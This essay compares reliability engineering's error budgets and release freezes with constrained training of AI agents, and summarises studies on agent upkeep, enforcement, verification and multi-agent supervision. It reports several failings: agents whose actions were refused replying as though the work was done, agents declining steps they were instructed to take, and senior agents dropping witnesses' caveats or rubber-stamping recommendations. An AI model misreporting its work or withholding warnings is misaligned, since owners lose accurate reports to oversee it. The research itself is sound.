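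Google records how engineers spend their time. If a team goes over the cap, managers pass the excess work back to the developers, for example by reassigning bugs to them or putting them on call. Developers who build a system that needs constant attention therefore end up helping to run it.

Owners could do the same with agents. If a coding agent's changes keep setting off alerts, the owner can put those alerts in that agent's queue. The cap needs more thought, because Google also relies on hiring engineers who quickly get bored of doing tasks by hand and can write software to do them instead. Nothing similar pushes an agent to stop renewing certificates one at a time, so the owner would have to specify in its instructions when to write a script.

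### How close is this to constrained training?

The main parts of an error budget have counterparts in Lagrangian training:

| Reliability engineering | Constrained training | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Service level indicator | Failure signal | 1 on a day with an outage, otherwise 0 |
| Service level objective | Limit | Outages on at most 5% of days |
| Overspent budget | Raised multiplier | 12 points for each unit of total excess |
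| Release freeze | Sharply raised multiplier | A penalty so high that upkeep comes before tickets |

The multiplier also keeps a running total, but over all of training. Google's budgets cover only a recent period, such as the last quarter, so old failures eventually stop counting.

A freeze is much cruder than a rising multiplier because it is either on or off. Google mentions more gradual alternatives, such as slowing releases when the budget is nearly used up.

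A more important difference is that a multiplier changes an agent only during training, so raising it won't help a finished agent that starts to miss its target unless training resumes. A freeze works immediately on a live system because it changes what people or agents are allowed to do.

A freeze also reduces the work the owner gets, whereas a penalty in training changes only the reward. Suppose the support agent is rewarded only for closing tickets, but may not close any for four days after every outage. Assume that it does only upkeep on those four days and has no outages during them. With 3 units of upkeep on normal days, it averages 5.8 tickets a day over the long run, compared with 5.7 for 2 units and 5.5 for 4 units. The freeze therefore makes 3 units the agent's best plan without any penalty in the reward. But the agent closes no tickets on one day in six, so the owner gets 4.8 points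 of value a day. A 24-point penalty produces the same upkeep and gives the owner 5.8 points a day.

Freezing feature work makes the most sense when that work causes the failures. Changes cause most of Google's outages, so stopping changes makes the service safer immediately. But a freeze doesn't help with a certificate that is about to expire unless somebody uses the time to renew it.

Finally, engineers who know the rule can anticipate a freeze. An agent would do so only if it had experienced freezes in training or its instructions explained them, and even then it might not act on that knowledge consistently. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that agent designers can learn from human organisations, but warn that standard organisational theories don't account for how inconsistently language-model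 agents keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange.

### How error budgets fail

An indicator can look healthy while users have a bad experience. Google gives the example of a search page whose servers respond quickly but which is slow to use because of its JavaScript, the code that runs in the browser. Only a measurement taken in the browser would show the problem.

Averages can also hide slow requests. In another of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds, but 5% take 20 times as long, or about a second. If all the other requests take 50 milliseconds, the average is about 98 milliseconds, which would meet a target of under 100. Google recommends setting separate targets for the slowest requests.

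Thurgood's policy also covers miscategorized errors. A team has to work on reliability if errors that should have used up the budget weren't counted, but it may carry on with features if the errors that were counted affected no users. A monitor that miscounts causes the same problem in constrained training.

Teams don't always apply the freeze either. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, calculate that a single outage using up a month's budget would stop releases for a month, and admit that this may be unacceptable in practice. They suggest a "silver bullet", which lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze. To keep it rare, they would treat each use as a failure that needs its own investigation. Google Cloud describes a milder policy, under which engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the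 root cause.

Freezes can also cause new outages. If developers keep writing features they can't release, the changes pile up and then go live together. Hilton and colleagues have seen an unusual number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze. A coding agent could build up a much larger backlog in the same time, so an owner who freezes releases should also stop the agent from starting new features. A milder option for a human team is to raise the share of reliability work, for example from 5% to 50%, until the service meets its objective again.

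The period over which a team counts failures also matters. If the budget resets every calendar month, exceeding it on day 1 halts releases for the rest of the month, whereas exceeding it on day 28 may have no consequences. Hilton and colleagues recommend counting the last 30 days instead. A calendar month would be especially bad for an agent that loses reward only if it misses the monthly target. If a two-hour outage on day 2 made it miss the target, it would lose nothing more from further outages that month.

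The biggest gap for upkeep is that an availability budget covers only failures that have already happened. An unpatched flaw or an untested backup uses none of that budget until an attacker breaks in or a disk fails. Thurgood's policy lets security fixes through during a freeze but doesn't require anyone to write them. An owner can add an objective for such work, such as installing 99% of critical patches within 14 days. Even a complete set of objectives won't catch everything, since a major outage can happen without any component failing. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, October 2026) devotes a chapter to anticipating such outages.

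### Service level objectives for agents

An owner can also set objectives for the agent itself. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deng and colleagues have proposed "Agent Service Level Objectives". Beheshti and colleagues' own manifesto calls for targets that cover an agent's speed, factual accuracy, faithfulness to its goal and compliance with rules. They also want a contract that states what an owner has delegated to an agent and how to revoke that delegation. They argue that no established framework yet measures these qualities when several agents work together.

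Most of the qualities they list concern work that somebody asked for. An upkeep objective would have to count duties that fell due, whether or not anybody mentioned them. Its indicator could be the share of due renewals the agent completed on time.

Such an objective works only if the duty comes up often enough. A single website under the 47-day limit needs about eight renewals a year, so a 99% target would allow one late renewal about every 12 years. The owner of a single site is better off with a deadline and an alert. A hosting company with 1,000 sites has about 8,000 renewals a year and can allow about 80 late ones under the same target, which is enough to show whether an agent is getting worse.

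Errors also compound over the steps in a task, as they do over a long list of duties. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't correct mistakes completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99.9% of them, it would need to get 99.999% of its steps right.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that this pattern of compounding errors fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In a test where agents followed a hidden chain of links, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four steps but only 27% of the time with sixteen. The models in the study are mostly small or old, so current agents should complete many more steps before failing. Mittal recommends measuring reliability per step and checking intermediate results, because agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. Shortening the history the agent could see, a common way to save money, made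 reliability fall faster.

### Showing an agent its duties or enforcing them

An agent with a list of its outstanding work may still not act on it. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared ways of using such a list. They gave agents projects with up to 18 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again. An agent succeeded only if it did every permitted step exactly once and nothing it shouldn't have.

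These are the results for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, with 128 runs for each figure:

| What the agent received | Without reasoning before each reply | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction for the current request, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a program that refused wrong actions | 98% | 95% |

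Without reasoning, the agent often repeated a finished step even though the checklist marked it done. With reasoning, the conversation alone was enough for most runs, and the difference between instructing and enforcing was no longer statistically significant. An owner with a strong reasoning model may therefore gain little from enforcement on projects like these.

When Qwen3-235B had to write its own status list, without reasoning, it succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 55% when it had the accurate checklist. Nobody checked the list it wrote for errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task influences an agent more than reading it does. An owner can easily try having the agent keep a list, but the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely used the checklists they had.

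The enforcing program could refuse a wrong action but couldn't make the agent take a required one, so most of the remaining errors were omissions. This limit is why enforcing an upkeep duty means blocking the agent's other work, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues examined 68 omissions by Qwen3-235B. In 35 of them, the program had wrongly marked a permitted step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined a step it had been told to carry out, and in the other 16 it entered the wrong code or order number.

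Refusals can also mislead the owner. In 70 of the 86 cases where the program refused actions by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply read as though it had done the work. Telling the agent about the refusal in the same turn eliminated the problem.

Enforcement also depends on the program having correct information. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, the program still matched about 98% of them to the right step. But one wrong match can spoil a 44-turn run, and success with enforcement fell from 100% to 78%. With instructions alone, success fell from 92% to 58% because the agent obeyed confident but wrong instructions.

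In tests on two existing benchmarks, whether enforcement helped depended on the task and the model. On airline customer service, where a written policy settles which actions are allowed, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried to break the policy. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from ordinary text that a planned action has become due, showing Qwen3-235B the list worked better (77%) than enforcement (70% to 72%). For Qwen3.6-35B, one form of enforcement was worse than no help, at 55% compared with 63%. The program refused about 22 actions per run, even though 17 of them were due.

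A program can read a certificate's expiry date, so it can safely enforce renewal. It would be much riskier to let a program enforce a duty that begins when "customers seem unhappy with the checkout".

### Giving the checking to another agent

Google makes a separate team responsible for reliability, and an owner could likewise make a separate agent responsible for upkeep. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, studied this approach for verification, an agent's checks on its own work. They had GPT-5.5 label the output from 193 single-agent runs on command-line tasks. Verification took up at most 14% of the output, was almost absent early on and peaked just before the agent stopped.

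Of the third of runs that devoted the smallest share of their output to verification, 36% succeeded, compared with 74% of the third that devoted the largest share. No successful run skipped verification entirely. This doesn't prove that more checking would have rescued the failed runs, because a stuck agent may never produce anything worth checking, and the comparison mixes different models and agent programs.

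The researchers then tried six common ways of dividing work among several agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents went off track two to five times as often as a single agent, mostly by repeating something another agent had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of the messages they sent each other were irrelevant to the recipient. Newly assigned agents also made more errors in their first two steps, because they lacked background information.

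Shen and colleagues designed a system called GAD to avoid these problems. An agent splits off part of a task only when it finds a reason to. Every agent sees the original instruction, its own goal and the conditions for finishing. An agent can't declare its task complete by itself. A program first runs any automatic checks, then a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the whole history, reviews the evidence for each condition.

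| Tasks solved with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Hard-51 (51 coding tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Best other system with several agents | 65.2% | 43.1% |
| GAD | 71.9% | 66.7% |

GAD solved one more task than the best single agent on Hard-51 and 13 more on Terminal-Bench. Dividing the work explains only part of the Terminal-Bench gain. GAD split up only 15 of the 89 tasks and solved 7 of those, compared with 3 when the researchers reran them without splitting. The independent review may account for much of the remaining gain, although the experiments don't isolate its effect.

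This suggests having a second agent decide whether the work is finished, using a written list of conditions that includes the upkeep duties. If the list covered only the main objective, the reviewer would let the same omissions through. Feng and colleagues' guard model played a similar role when it listed missing security checks just before the agent stopped.

### Do senior agents pass the warnings on?

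When several agents share work, one often combines the others' reports into a final answer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether these senior agents do what their role requires, which they call "role integrity". Eight models played senior roles in simulations based on real records from scientific peer review, the US Supreme Court and UK parliamentary inquiries. The researchers planted specific problems in the material each senior agent received.

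| The senior agent's duty | Failure measured | Role title and task only | With a list of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh reviews of a paper by their arguments | Followed three vague reviews over one detailed review | 48% | 28% |
| Report witnesses' evidence with its limits | Dropped both limits that a witness had stated | 47% | 33% |

In the court cases, the judge's duty was to check lawyers' statements against the record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated a planted false statement, though the models may have memorized some of the real cases.

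The peer review figure overstates the neglect. Even when they saw no reviews, the models reached the "wrong" decision, meaning one that differed from the conference's real decision, for 31% of papers. The vague majority therefore added about 17 percentage points on average, ranging from none for Claude Opus 5 to 47 for GLM-5.3. Listing the duties removed this increase, but it also made agents less likely to follow a majority whose reviews were detailed and well argued.

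The dropped limits are more relevant to upkeep. Suppose a maintenance agent reports that last night's backup finished but that nobody has tried to restore it. If the senior agent tells the owner only that the backup finished, the owner has no reason to ask for a test. How often this happens is uncertain, because three human annotators who labelled the same sample of reports put the rate anywhere from 14% to 85%. They agreed more about the effect of listing the duties, which led to fewer dropped limits by the majority's labels and by those of two of the three annotators.

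A second layer of supervision added little. In the peer review simulation, one agent wrote a recommendation and another made the final decision with access to the same paper and reviews. Without a list of duties, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to override recommendations based only on counting votes, it agreed in 891 of 939.

A more capable model isn't necessarily better at these duties. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index but last on Xie and colleagues' combined score. An owner should therefore test a senior agent on the duty itself, for instance by planting a warning in a maintenance report and checking whether it reaches the final summary. For the most important duties, the owner can have an ordinary program copy the maintenance agent's open items into the summary word for word.
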